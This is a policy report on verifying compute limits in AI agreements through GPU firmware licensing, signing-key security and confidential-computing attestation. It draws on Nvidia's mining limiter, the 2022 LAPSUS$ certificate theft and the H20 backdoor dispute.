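The design needs a chip that verifies its firmware, prevents rollback to older versions and has memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 meets all three requirements. The brief mentions firmware authentication and rollback protection, and rollback protection requires some secure memory. The inference seems sound, but public documents do not show how much of that memory is free.

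The chip has to remember which licenses it has used, or its owner could reuse one forever. Petrie suggests recording them in spare fuses, which a chip can burn but not restore, and guesses that tens or hundreds of bits might be free. That amount limits how many licenses the chip can accept. If 100 bits are free and each new license burns one, each license would have to cover about 22 days for the chip to last six years. Petrie's example license would run out after about six days, so the chip would need almost 380 bits.

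Longer licenses weaken the emergency stop that Petrie wants regulators to have. An owner who had just loaded a 22-day license could finish about a fifth of the 100-day training run described earlier before the chips halted. A chip also loses the rest of its license when it is turned off, so restarts would use up the fuses faster.

Petrie offers an alternative for chips without enough secure memory. At each start, the chip would generate a request containing a random number, and the regulator would sign a reply valid only for that request. This would prevent the owner from reusing a reply, without the chip having to keep a permanent record, but the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

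In April 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months, and that it could be deployed within a year. A more secure version in new hardware would take two to four years. Petrie notes that the details of Nvidia's chips are not public, which makes the shorter estimates hard to check.

### Weaknesses that Petrie lists

The design has little protection against physical attacks. Someone with the right equipment might interfere with the meter or with the mechanism that halts the chip. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and canceling the license if their readings differ, but accepts that tampering is generally difficult to prevent. Petrie's main defense is that delicate work on one chip may be expensive and unreliable when repeated on thousands.

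How much that helps depends on the agreement's compute cap. Breaking a cap of 10^27 operations within a year would require modifying about 79,000 H100s. Breaking a cap of 10^24 would require only 79, and a state could probably have specialists work on each one. Under either cap, a software flaw would be worse than a physical one, because a method that worked on one chip might work on all of them.

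Owners could also save up licenses, so Petrie proposes that regulators ask for attested proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more. Someone who stole the regulator's key could produce valid licenses, and someone who stole Nvidia's firmware key could replace the licensing firmware. Thieves took Nvidia signing certificates in 2022, though firmware may rely on different keys. To protect the licenses, Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each one, or that a chip accept a license signed by, say, two thirds of them.

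Joint signing would also help persuade states to install the firmware. A state is unlikely to install firmware that lets a foreign regulator stop its data centers by withholding a signature, even if the state intends to comply. But if every state had to sign, any one of them could shut down the others' chips in the same way. Requiring signatures from only two-thirds of the states avoids giving one state that power, although a large enough group would still have it.

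Even perfect licensing would reveal little about what a chip was computing. At 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, a run of 10^27 operations would use about five million of Petrie's example licenses. If Google's roughly five million H100-equivalents were all H100s, they would use that many in under six days of ordinary work. Licensing can keep an unapproved owner from using chips and limit how much computing a small owner can do, but a verifier would need other evidence to find a forbidden run inside a very large approved company.

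### Owners who refuse the update

Licensing offers an owner no direct benefit and creates a risk of losing the use of the chips. The owner's simplest response is to keep the old firmware. Neither Nvidia nor a regulator can install new firmware on an H100 if its owner never downloads it.

Rollback protection only prevents owners from returning to older firmware after they update. The chip stores a minimum version number, often called a ratchet, that can rise but never fall, and it will not start firmware below that number. Installing the licensing firmware and raising the ratchet therefore blocks older versions, but if the owner never installs it, the ratchet stays where it was and the older versions still work.

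A verifier should also not assume that every update raises the ratchet. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that Nvidia does not support going back to version 1.7.1 or earlier after Hopper firmware 1.8.0, which may or may not mean that the chip blocks the downgrade. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a chapter titled "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade", so at least some parts of the server can apparently go back to older firmware. Petrie wants the chip's attestation report to include the ratchet's value, but isn't sure whether it already does.

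Governments and vendors can penalize owners who refuse to update. Petrie prefers a legal requirement. Without one, the US government could make the update a condition of easier approval for future chip purchases, or Nvidia could make it a condition of the warranty. Nvidia already ties some features to recent firmware. By August 2025, owners needed Hopper firmware 1.8.0 to use confidential computing on an H100, including the mode that protects eight connected GPUs as a group. A cloud company whose customers want that protection has a commercial reason to update.

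These incentives work on owners who still want something from Nvidia or the US government. A state already cut off from new chips has no future purchases to lose and probably no warranty. It can also keep using an old driver if a newer one requires the licensing firmware, although it would miss later fixes and features.

| Measure | Owner who wants support or new chips | Chip kept offline |
|---|---|---|
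| Rollback protection | Prevents a return to old firmware after the update | Same, but cannot deliver the update |
| New drivers that require new firmware | Strong pressure if the owner needs the new driver | No effect while the old driver is good enough |
| Warranty or future purchases | Refusal means losing repairs or supply | Little effect if the owner has neither |
| New features | A reason to update if customers want them | Little effect |
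| Attested minimum version | A remote verifier can reject old firmware | An inspector must reach the chip |
| Expiring license | The chip stops without renewal | The chip stops, if it already has the licensing firmware |

An expiring license is the only one of these measures that can stop an offline chip without anyone visiting it, but someone has to install the license first. A regulator could then refuse to renew it until the owner installed the latest security fixes. CNAS lists this pressure to update as a benefit of offline licensing because the updates would also strengthen other mechanisms on the chip.

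A minimum version can apply to isolated chips if inspectors can access them. Nvidia supports checking attestation reports locally on systems without a network connection, but warns that the verifier's information about revoked certificates may be out of date. An inspector could bring an up-to-date copy of that information.

An owner's refusal to update a chip is also useful evidence if the verifier knows the chip exists. If the owner of a declared H100 cannot show that it runs the required firmware, the verifier can demand that the owner retire the chip or attach monitoring equipment to it. An owner who wants to look compliant will therefore probably update every declared chip and do any forbidden work on undeclared ones. Updates could add verification to many chips with known owners, but they would do almost nothing about chips that were already untraced.

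### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried before to restrict what customers could do with its GPUs. In early 2021, people were buying large numbers of gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid them for having their computers perform a particular calculation. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that drivers for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect this calculation and run it at about half speed. Nvidia wanted more cards to go to gamers, and it introduced a separate line of processors for miners.

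Nvidia did not apply the limit to cards that customers already owned, as it told the magazine PC Gamer. The magazine thought that slowing those cards would have been unfair and might have had legal consequences. When Nvidia extended the limit to three more models in May 2021, it again included only newly made cards, which carried a "Lite Hash Rate" label (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). The case therefore tests whether a vendor's restriction can hold, but not whether owners would accept one on hardware they had already bought.

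The first failure was Nvidia's own mistake. In March 2021, within three weeks of the RTX 3060's launch, the company released a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiting code. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that removing the driver from the website did not solve the problem because people had already copied it and the cards accepted its valid Nvidia signature. The driver also had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it. The damage was partial because some of the other checks still worked and the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

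Nvidia repaired the limit on new cards. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021) reports that the revised models had firmware that required a minimum driver version, so they would not work with older drivers that lacked the limit. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May had the corresponding change. This is the same idea as tying AI chip firmware to drivers, and Nvidia could rely on it because it installed the new firmware before selling the cards.

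The extended limit lasted almost a year before outsiders fully overcame it on some cards. The mining software company NiceHash announced the workaround on May 7, 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). Nvidia itself removed the limit that October. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the new driver's release notes didn't mention the change, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* confirmed the removal with a test. Ethereum had stopped using GPUs for mining by then, so the limit no longer had much purpose.

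A year of partial success was useful to Nvidia because its problem was a temporary shortage. It would be much less useful for an agreement that has to last as long as old chips remain in service, which could be six years or more. Owners of AI chips also have more money at stake per chip than miners had per card. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit, while an H100 renting for nearly $3 an hour brings in about $70 a day before costs.

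Offline licensing has some advantages over the mining limit. The limit had to recognize one kind of calculation and leave every other kind alone, and Smith notes that Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognize. A license only has to switch the chip on or off, which is partly why Petrie thinks it would be simpler to build. There are also far fewer owners of large AI clusters than there were miners, so inspectors could visit them. But a state could put much more expertise than a mining software company into defeating a license.

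A mistaken release would be just as hard to undo. Petrie warns that chips can keep using any signed firmware whose version number meets the required minimum, even if it is flawed. If Nvidia accidentally released firmware without the license check, an owner could install it and never need another license. Nvidia could release a corrected version and raise the minimum, but the owner could decline that update.

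## The 2022 theft of Nvidia signing certificates and trust in vendor-signed firmware

Any firmware retrofit for an Nvidia chip depends on Nvidia's signature. Someone who could forge that signature could write firmware with no license check or usage meter, and the chip would run it. In February 2022, hackers broke into Nvidia and stole the certificates and keys needed to sign Windows software in the company's name. There is no public evidence that they also took the keys for GPU firmware, but the case shows how a vendor can lose a signing key and how long the effects can last.

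### What LAPSUS$ took and what it wanted

Nvidia confirmed an intrusion on February 23. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, a spokesperson said the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and begun leaking it. Nvidia had found no evidence of ransomware.

The intruders called themselves LAPSUS$. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), an official US report, describes them as a loosely organized group that included teenagers. They used known methods, such as paying insiders for access and hijacking phone numbers to intercept login codes.

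LAPSUS$ claimed to have had administrator access for about a week and to have copied a terabyte of data. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*, an article from March 2022, lists what the group said it had: hardware schematics, driver source code, firmware, private tools and "everything about Falcon", a security technology inside Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia did not confirm the list or the amount. The Cyber Safety Review Board puts the amount released at about 150 gigabytes. The Board refers to Nvidia only as a technology company, but cites articles that name it.

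The group first demanded that Nvidia release an update removing its limit on cryptocurrency mining. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets* reported that on March 1 the group also demanded that Nvidia make its Windows, macOS and Linux drivers open source forever. When the extortion failed, the group offered to sell a way around the mining limit for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. The Board could not establish whether anyone paid.

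### Why Windows accepted expired certificates

The leaked files included two code-signing certificates. A certificate authority, a company that vouches for identities online, issues such a certificate to confirm that a particular public key belongs to a particular software maker. Windows uses the certificate to check who signed a program. Anyone who downloaded the files could sign their own software as Nvidia.

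ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* reports that the first malware signed with the certificates appeared a day after the leak. The malware researchers found included a password stealer and a program for controlling other people's computers. The certificates were used even though one had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018.

Windows accepted drivers signed with the stolen certificates because Microsoft did not want old hardware to stop working. Drivers have deep access to the operating system, so Windows normally refuses to load one without a trusted signature, but it did not reject drivers because their certificates had expired. In 2016, Microsoft began requiring new drivers to go through its own signing service. It made exceptions for computers upgraded from older versions of Windows, computers with Secure Boot turned off, and drivers signed with certificates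 issued before July 29, 2015 (Microsoft, 2016). Both Nvidia certificates were issued before that date, one of them by two days.

Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* warned that revoking the certificates might block older, genuine Nvidia drivers. Petri reported that, in the meantime, Microsoft's David Weston advised administrators to set their own policy to block the drivers or allow only specific Nvidia versions.

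Later revocation did not end the abuse. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* describes a malicious driver, signed with the revoked Nvidia certificate, that surfaced in September 2022. The driver belonged to a family built to shut down security software, and Sophos linked that family to attackers who use the Cuba ransomware.

Microsoft went further in its April 2026 update and began withdrawing default trust from every driver signed under the old program. Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, explains that a Windows 11 computer first records which drivers it loads, for at least 100 hours and three restarts. It then starts blocking the old drivers only if it loaded none during that period, other than those on a list of reputable exceptions. A week before Microsoft announced the change, MalwareBazaar, a database of malware samples, recorded the latest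 of 45 sightings that matched a rule for the leaked certificate.

The general fix came four years after the leak, even though Microsoft can update most Windows computers automatically. Nvidia has no comparable way to update a GPU whose owner keeps it offline.

### Windows certificates and GPU firmware keys

"Hackers stole Nvidia's signing keys" is a fair summary of the theft, but it can give the impression that they could sign firmware for an H100. Several different secrets are involved:

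| Secret | What relies on it | What a thief could do with it | Stolen in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys for Windows certificates | Windows | Pass off a program or driver as Nvidia's | Yes, for two expired certificates |
| GPU firmware signing keys | The GPU's root of trust | Make chips run altered firmware | No public evidence |
| Attestation key inside each H100 | A remote verifier | Impersonate that chip | Nvidia keeps no copies to steal |

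The stolen certificates worked because Windows trusted the authority that had issued them. When a GPU starts, its root of trust checks firmware against a key that Nvidia chose when it designed the chip, and does not rely on that authority. Most AI servers also run Linux, so the Windows exception that helped the malware authors would not apply to the servers' drivers.

None of the accounts above reports the theft of a firmware signing key. One could still have been stolen, since LAPSUS$ released only about 15 percent of what it claimed to have and Nvidia did not publish an inventory. But the group's behavior is some evidence that it had no such key. It wanted to sell a way around the mining limit, and the tool it released supposedly worked without changing the GPU's firmware. With a firmware key, it could have offered signed firmware that had no limit.

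Source code and documents about Falcon, if the group really had them, would still make it easier for an attacker to look for flaws in a GPU's security, and an attacker who finds a suitable flaw does not need the key.

### From the theft to monitoring firmware

The 2022 theft is better evidence for some parts of the case against vendor-signed monitoring than for others.

Nvidia has sold about six million Hopper chips, which run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so trust in that firmware depends on very few keys. Using separate keys for different products would limit the damage from one theft, but each model's key would still be a single point of failure for that model.

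It is less certain whether someone could steal a firmware key. The Cyber Safety Review Board asks how companies breached by LAPSUS$, a loose group that included several juveniles, would fare against a state. The worry is reasonable, and a state would have far more to gain from Nvidia's firmware key than LAPSUS$ did. But both stolen certificates had expired years earlier, and a company may guard an expired key less carefully than one it uses for every release. The theft shows that intruders got deep into Nvidia's systems, but it is weak evidence of how well Nvidia protects its firmware keys.

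A thief who had the key would still have to write working firmware and install it on the chips. Installing it is a serious obstacle for ordinary criminals because the victim does not want the firmware. But a party cheating on an agreement owns the chips and can install the firmware like any other update.

Attestation might expose the forgery, because the fingerprint of altered firmware would not match any that Nvidia had published. This works only if the chip takes the fingerprint using a component that the forged firmware cannot control. Otherwise, the forged firmware could report the genuine version's fingerprint.

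The argument's last claim is that chips in use could not stop trusting the stolen key. Two leaks from the PC industry help show when that is true.

In spring 2023, thieves stole a firmware signing key from the computer maker MSI. The security researcher Alex Matrosov warned that MSI, unlike Dell and HP, had no automated patching process and so could not revoke keys as they could (Schneier 2023, *Micro-Star International Signing Key Stolen*). His company, Binarly, also found Intel Boot Guard keys in the leak. Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware as it starts. It recognizes the right key from a fingerprint that the manufacturer burns permanently into the machine, so an update cannot replace the fingerprint.

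Binarly disclosed the other case, known as PKfail, in July 2024. Hundreds of computer models had shipped with a test key from the firmware supplier AMI. The key's label warned manufacturers not to trust it, and its private half had leaked. Manufacturers could fix this with a firmware update because PCs store the key in rewritable memory, but each owner had to install the update.

The H100 seems closer to the Boot Guard case, since its first checks run from read-only memory. If the chip's only firmware key is fixed in that memory or in fuses, nobody can replace it. Designers can avoid this by including spare keys and a fuse that disables the compromised one, but it is unclear whether the H100 has them. Even if it does, the chip would need an instruction to switch keys, and an owner using forged firmware would not deliver it.

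A leaked firmware key could therefore let the owner of any affected chip defeat its monitoring, perhaps permanently. No such leak from Nvidia is publicly known, but an agreement that has to last as long as old chips stay useful should have a plan for one.

### When Nvidia itself signs

Someone can get firmware signed without stealing the key by persuading or forcing the key's owner to sign it. LAPSUS$ tried this when it demanded that Nvidia release an update without the mining limit. Nvidia refused, but a company would find it harder to refuse a government.

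Attackers can also get a valid signature by deceiving the company that holds the key. After using the stolen Nvidia certificate, the attackers that Sophos studied got their drivers signed through Microsoft's certification program, while Microsoft still had full control of its key. Of the 11 related drivers that Sophos found, seven carried Microsoft's signature and one carried Nvidia's.

In the best-known attempt to compel a signature, a US judge ordered Apple in February 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone that San Bernardino County, California, had issued to an employee who later took part in a mass shooting. The FBI wanted a version of the operating system that would allow unlimited passcode guesses. iPhones run only software that Apple has signed, so only Apple could supply it. Apple refused, and the Justice Department dropped the case in March after getting into the phone another way.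 No appeals court decided whether the government could force a company to write and sign such software.

A similar order to Nvidia would worry other states. The US government could have the company sign firmware that spied on chips abroad or shut them down. It could also ask for firmware that underreported computing in American data centers, which would be a serious problem for an agreement because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. The US would have the same concerns about Huawei and the Chinese government.

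### The dispute over the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's cyber regulator said it had met with Nvidia about "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator said US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, according to press coverage that Schneier (2025) quotes in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

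Nvidia denied the accusation. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not. He argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit any such feature. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, was skeptical of the accusation because the regulator had given so little detail.

The regulator did not name the experts. American researchers had proposed such features, and the Chip Security Act, introduced two months earlier, would have required location checks on exported chips, but these proposals are not evidence that the H20 already had such features.

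A reader of Schneier's blog also pointed out that a shutdown command has to reach the chip, and a military data center would be cut off from outside networks. The reader added that a chip could instead need regular permission to keep running, but that this would be very easy to notice. An expiring license like Petrie's works this way. It can be effective on an isolated chip, but nobody could plausibly hide it from the owner.

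Nvidia's denial seems more credible than the accusation, but it covers only the chips as Nvidia sold them. Nvidia can use its signing key to change what the chips do if their owners install its updates, so a Chinese company that fully believed the denial could still have a good reason to refuse new firmware.

Later events have made such reassurance harder. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes a November 2026 interview with Bill Foster, a US congressman who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, in MIT Technology Review. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet the bill's location requirements, though "they never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's industry association had publicly called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March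 2026.

Kahan (2026), in the Hebrew-language article *What Isn't Nvidia Telling?*, goes beyond what Foster said by presenting the conversation as an admission that Nvidia can track its chips. Foster said that Nvidia could build what the bill requires, which is compatible with the company's denial that the H20 had hidden tracking.

Two weeks later, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence program compulsory for foreign cloud companies. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that there will also be on-site inspections. The program is not a backdoor, because owners know it is there. But it shows that Nvidia is willing to monitor foreign customers' chips to support US export policy, and Chinese officials are unlikely to be much reassured that the monitoring is disclosed.

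### Remedies, and which ones suit old chips

Several established techniques could make a vendor's signature more trustworthy. Most change how Nvidia signs firmware or how a verifier checks it, so they do not need new chips.

| Remedy | Against a stolen key | Against harmful signing by the vendor | For chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-protected key | Makes copying much harder | No help | Yes |
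| Signatures from several parties | A thief must rob several of them | The others can refuse | Possibly, by splitting the existing key |
| Public log of signed firmware | Exposes unlisted versions | Exposes secret versions | Yes, if the chip supports attestation |
| Reproducible builds | No help | Reveals hidden changes | Yes, for new firmware |
| Revocation | Can end the key's use | Can block a known bad version | Partly |

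**Hardware-protected keys** are stored in a device that produces signatures without revealing the keys. Nvidia may already use such devices for GPU firmware. They would stop a thief from copying the keys, but an intruder who controlled the signing system could still use the device to sign firmware. According to Waxman, Microsoft's old driver program left each company to protect its own keys, which led to thefts, whereas Microsoft now signs approved drivers with keys it protects itself. That made theft harder, but attackers could still trick Microsoft into signing malware.

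Requiring signatures from several parties would help protect against both stolen keys and government orders to release harmful firmware. If, for illustration, each key had a 2 percent chance of being stolen each year and thefts were independent, a single key would have about an 11 percent chance of being stolen over six years. If three organizations each held a key and firmware needed two of their signatures, the chance that thieves would get enough keys in that time would fall to about 4 percent. If the three organizations were in rival countries, one government could not order a harmful release on its own.

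The read-only start-up code in an old chip cannot be changed to require a second signature. New firmware could require one for any code that loads after it, but the chip would still accept other firmware signed by Nvidia alone. A better option might be to split Nvidia's existing key into shares, so that several organizations had to cooperate to produce one ordinary signature, which existing chips would accept. However, Nvidia has held the whole key for years, and nobody could prove that it had destroyed every copy. Nvidia would also need the other organizations' approval for routine bug fixes.

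A public log would list the fingerprint of every firmware version that Nvidia signs, in a form that lets outsiders detect deleted or altered entries. The chip would not need to read the log, because a verifier would request an attestation report from the chip and reject any firmware that was not listed. This could work for the H100 but not for the A100, which lacks the necessary attestation. Nvidia could still sign a special version for one government, but inspected chips running it would fail the check unless the log listed it, which would reveal that it existed.

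**Reproducible builds** would let inspectors check what a listed firmware version does. They would compile the source code themselves and check that the result is identical to the firmware Nvidia released, apart from the signature. A match would show that Nvidia had not added anything to the code they had read, although they could still miss a well-hidden flaw in it. Nvidia would have to show them code that it considers a trade secret, perhaps in a secure room. The method cannot change the start-up code in chips already sold, so inspectors would have to examine that separately.

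Revocation is the hardest remedy to apply to old chips, for the reasons MSI's leak illustrates. A verifier can get part of the benefit by refusing reports from firmware signed with a compromised key, even if the chip still accepts that firmware. The Windows case suggests that a list of approved versions would be safer than a list of banned ones. Sophos notes that a certificate gets revoked only after someone notices malware and reports it. That could be too late if a forbidden training run takes 100 days.

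For declared H100s, the best combination is probably a well-protected key, a public log and source code that inspectors can compile. Nvidia could introduce all three without modifying the chips, and they would make it risky to release secretly altered firmware. They would do much less for A100s or for chips that inspectors cannot reach. A state that distrusted Nvidia's hardware as well as its firmware would still want monitoring equipment that does not depend on the company.

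## What confidential computing in deployed GPUs can prove

A list of approved firmware helps a verifier only if chips accurately report which firmware they are running. On the H100, that depends on the attestation built into confidential computing.

### One report, from factory to verdict

An inspector checking one H100 in a declared data center would rely on a chain of evidence that starts at the factory, where Nvidia burns a unique identity key into the chip and issues a certificate for it. Gu and colleagues worked out many of the later steps by intercepting messages on a server with eight H100s. They found evidence that only one security processor inside the GPU can read the identity key.

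As the GPU starts, it takes digital fingerprints of its firmware, called measurements. It combines some of them with its burned-in secret to make an attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, so a verifier can trace a report's signature back to the factory.

A checking program then collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver on the server. They form a chain that ends with Nvidia's root certificate. The owner could have tampered with the driver, so the program discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It also uses an Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

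If the chain is valid, the program requests the report. The report identifies the driver and firmware versions and contains 64 records, each with the fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The program downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions, checks their signature and compares the records with them. The GPU fails if a record does not match an allowed value.

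Nvidia can also do the comparison itself. Its Remote Attestation Service checks evidence from a GPU and returns a signed token. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the token contains an overall result of true or false and the random number used in the request. An inspector who chose that number and checked Nvidia's signature would not have to trust a checking program on the owner's server. The inspector could also run Nvidia's published tool on a trusted computer, but would still need Nvidia's reference values and revocation data.

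A GPU in full confidential mode accepts no work until it is marked as ready. The attestation software can do this after the GPU passes its check, but Nvidia's release notes say that users can also do it by hand. The step protects customers who want to check a GPU before trusting it with their data. An owner can still skip the check, so the inspector has to insist on seeing the attestation result.

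### What a pass leaves open

Nvidia describes attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and running authentic Nvidia firmware. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a platform for confidential AI, passing attestation also shows that a Hopper GPU is in confidential-computing mode. Since each GPU has its own identity key, an owner cannot present one H100 as two, and an inspector can match each attestation report to an entry in a register of chips.

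The measurements in the attestation report cover the GPU's firmware and settings but not its workload, so an H100 training a forbidden model could return the same measurements as one answering customers' questions.

The attestation report also omits the amount of computing done, and confidential mode makes this harder to measure. The chip's performance counters could in principle help meter usage. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Nvidia disables them in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is doing. A separate development mode keeps the counters readable, but GPUs in that mode fail attestation. To get both a valid report and a usage count, a verifier would need Nvidia to change its firmware or approve a new configuration.

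To measure how much else confidential mode hides, Gu and colleagues read every address in the part of an H100 that the server normally uses to control it. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the addresses returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02 percent in confidential mode. This helps protect a customer's privacy, but it removes information that a monitoring program on the server might have used.

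The certificates identify the GPU but not its owner, and they contain no information about other chips nearby. If an owner presents valid reports from 1,000 H100s, the inspector knows that the owner has access to at least 1,000, but the owner could have 500 more in the next room.

A pass also applies only to the moment of the check. An owner could pass, reset the GPU into ordinary mode and use it for something else until the next check. Baker and colleagues suggest checking at random times and requiring a fast answer, or using electricity meters to confirm that the chip has run continuously. They also suggest firmware that prevents owners from disabling secure boot, although hardware vendors' earlier attempts at this had exploitable flaws.

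### Which chips can produce a report

The H100 supports attestation, yet Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program attests only Blackwell and Rubin chips. The difference comes from the operating mode.

Fleet Intelligence attests GPUs running in ordinary mode, which Nvidia's *DEB Installation* says is possible only on Blackwell and newer chips. To be attested, a Hopper GPU must be in confidential mode and attached to a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the server's main processor encrypts so that the operator cannot read it. In confidential mode, attesting a single Blackwell GPU works the same way as on Hopper, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

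An owner of Blackwell chips could give a verifier regular reports without changing how the chips run. An owner of Hopper chips would have to move every job into a protected virtual machine, on a server whose main processor supports such machines. Millions of Hopper chips have been sold, so this requirement is a substantial obstacle to using their dormant features.

Ampere chips have no comparable option. A reply in the 2024 forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* described Ampere's version as more of a proof of concept for Hopper. Rubin is the third generation to support confidential computing, according to Red Hat (2026).

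| Chips | Attestation in confidential mode | Attestation in ordinary mode | Several GPUs in one protected virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere | No, proof of concept only | No | No |
| Nvidia Hopper | Yes | No | Eight, with unencrypted links between them |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200) | Yes | Yes | Up to eight, with encrypted links |
| Nvidia Rubin | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| AMD Instinct | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
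| Google TPU | Unclear, but Google has built or announced a version of confidential computing | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amazon Trainium | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Huawei Ascend | Unclear, but Huawei has built or announced a version of confidential computing | Unclear | Unclear |

The information about Google and Huawei, which comes from Baker and colleagues, does not establish that the TPUs or Ascend chips already in data centers could produce a report for an outsider. AMD's server processors can protect the virtual machine that uses an Nvidia GPU, but they are a separate product from AMD's accelerators. These four companies' chips made up more than a third of the computing power in the sales estimates above, so the gaps in the table matter. Some of these chips may well have suitable features.

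Nvidia's support extends to chips it made for China. Its August 2025 release notes give minimum firmware versions for using confidential mode on the H800 and H20. A Chinese owner could therefore be technically able to attest these chips, though the dispute over the H20 described in the last section suggests that Chinese officials would be reluctant to rely on Nvidia's service.

### What the mode costs

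*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a paper by employees of the company Confidential.ai, provides the most detailed recent measurements. It compares the same jobs run on a server with eight B200s when confidential computing is on and when it is off.

| Job | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a finished model, well-configured software | about 1–3% |
| Running a finished model, standard software | about 30–40% |
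| Training on eight GPUs | about 10–13% |

The company has a commercial interest in low figures, but the paper also reports the high ones and explains them. The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down. Most of the extra time goes into encrypted communication, including the instructions that the main processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode.

One small language model needed about 185 such instructions for each step in generating text. At 12 microseconds each, they added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5, which cut output by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling instructions in advance. In a simplified test, bundling a whole step reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

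Bundling helps less with training, because the GPUs keep exchanging intermediate results and Blackwell encrypts that traffic. At the measured rates, a training run that takes 100 days in ordinary mode would take about 111 to 115 days. Many owners could probably accept the delay if an agreement required it of everyone.

But the benchmark used only one server, whereas training a leading model takes thousands. According to Nvidia's release notes, confidential mode is incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a GPU exchange data with a network card without going through the server's main memory. In the benchmark, encrypted transfers between a GPU and main memory reached about 10 gigabytes a second, while a network card in a DGX H100 can send 50. If traffic between servers had to go through main memory, it would move at about a fifth of the card's speed, and the loss in a large training run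 could be much greater than 13 percent. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different generations of hardware.

Hopper has tighter limits, since its multi-GPU mode works only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs, all assigned to the same virtual machine. Data passing between the GPUs is unencrypted, and so is the H100's own memory, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out. This matters to a verifier less for secrecy, which is more the owner's concern, than because an owner who could alter the data between two attested chips could make them compute something other than what the software reported.

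Few owners seem to use confidential mode, judging by how few clouds have offered it. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found H100s with confidential computing available for production work only on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. No cloud company yet offered the Blackwell B100 with it. There appears to be no public figure for the share of GPUs running in confidential mode. A treaty that relied on the mode would have to get most owners to reconfigure their servers, and Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* says that all GPUs on a server must be in the mode.

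### Certifying a workload

The server's main processor can provide some of the information missing from the GPU's report by signing its own measurement of the software that the protected virtual machine loaded at launch. The IETF, an internet standards body, has published a draft by Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia of a common format for results that combine the two reports on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If a verifier had already examined the software in the virtual machine, the combined result would show that an approved system had started on a genuine GPU. It would not necessarily show which model or data the owner loaded afterwards.

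Baker and colleagues outline software that could go further and issue a certificate for each job. When loading a job, the owner would declare whether it trains or runs a model, and where in memory the model and data will be. Approved system software on the main processors and AI chips would compare this declaration with the code and the data moving through the chips. It could then sign a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. A limited open-source version already exists.

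The verifier also needs to know that the owner has handed over every certificate. Each chip could keep a count that the owner cannot alter. Alternatively, each certificate could record its computing time, and the verifier could check whether the total falls short of the hours available. A thousand H100s have 720,000 GPU-hours available in 30 days. If the certificates cover only 600,000 and the owner says the chips were never idle, the missing 120,000 hours equal about 167 chips running all month. Checking for a shortfall works only if the verifier knows how many chips the owner has.

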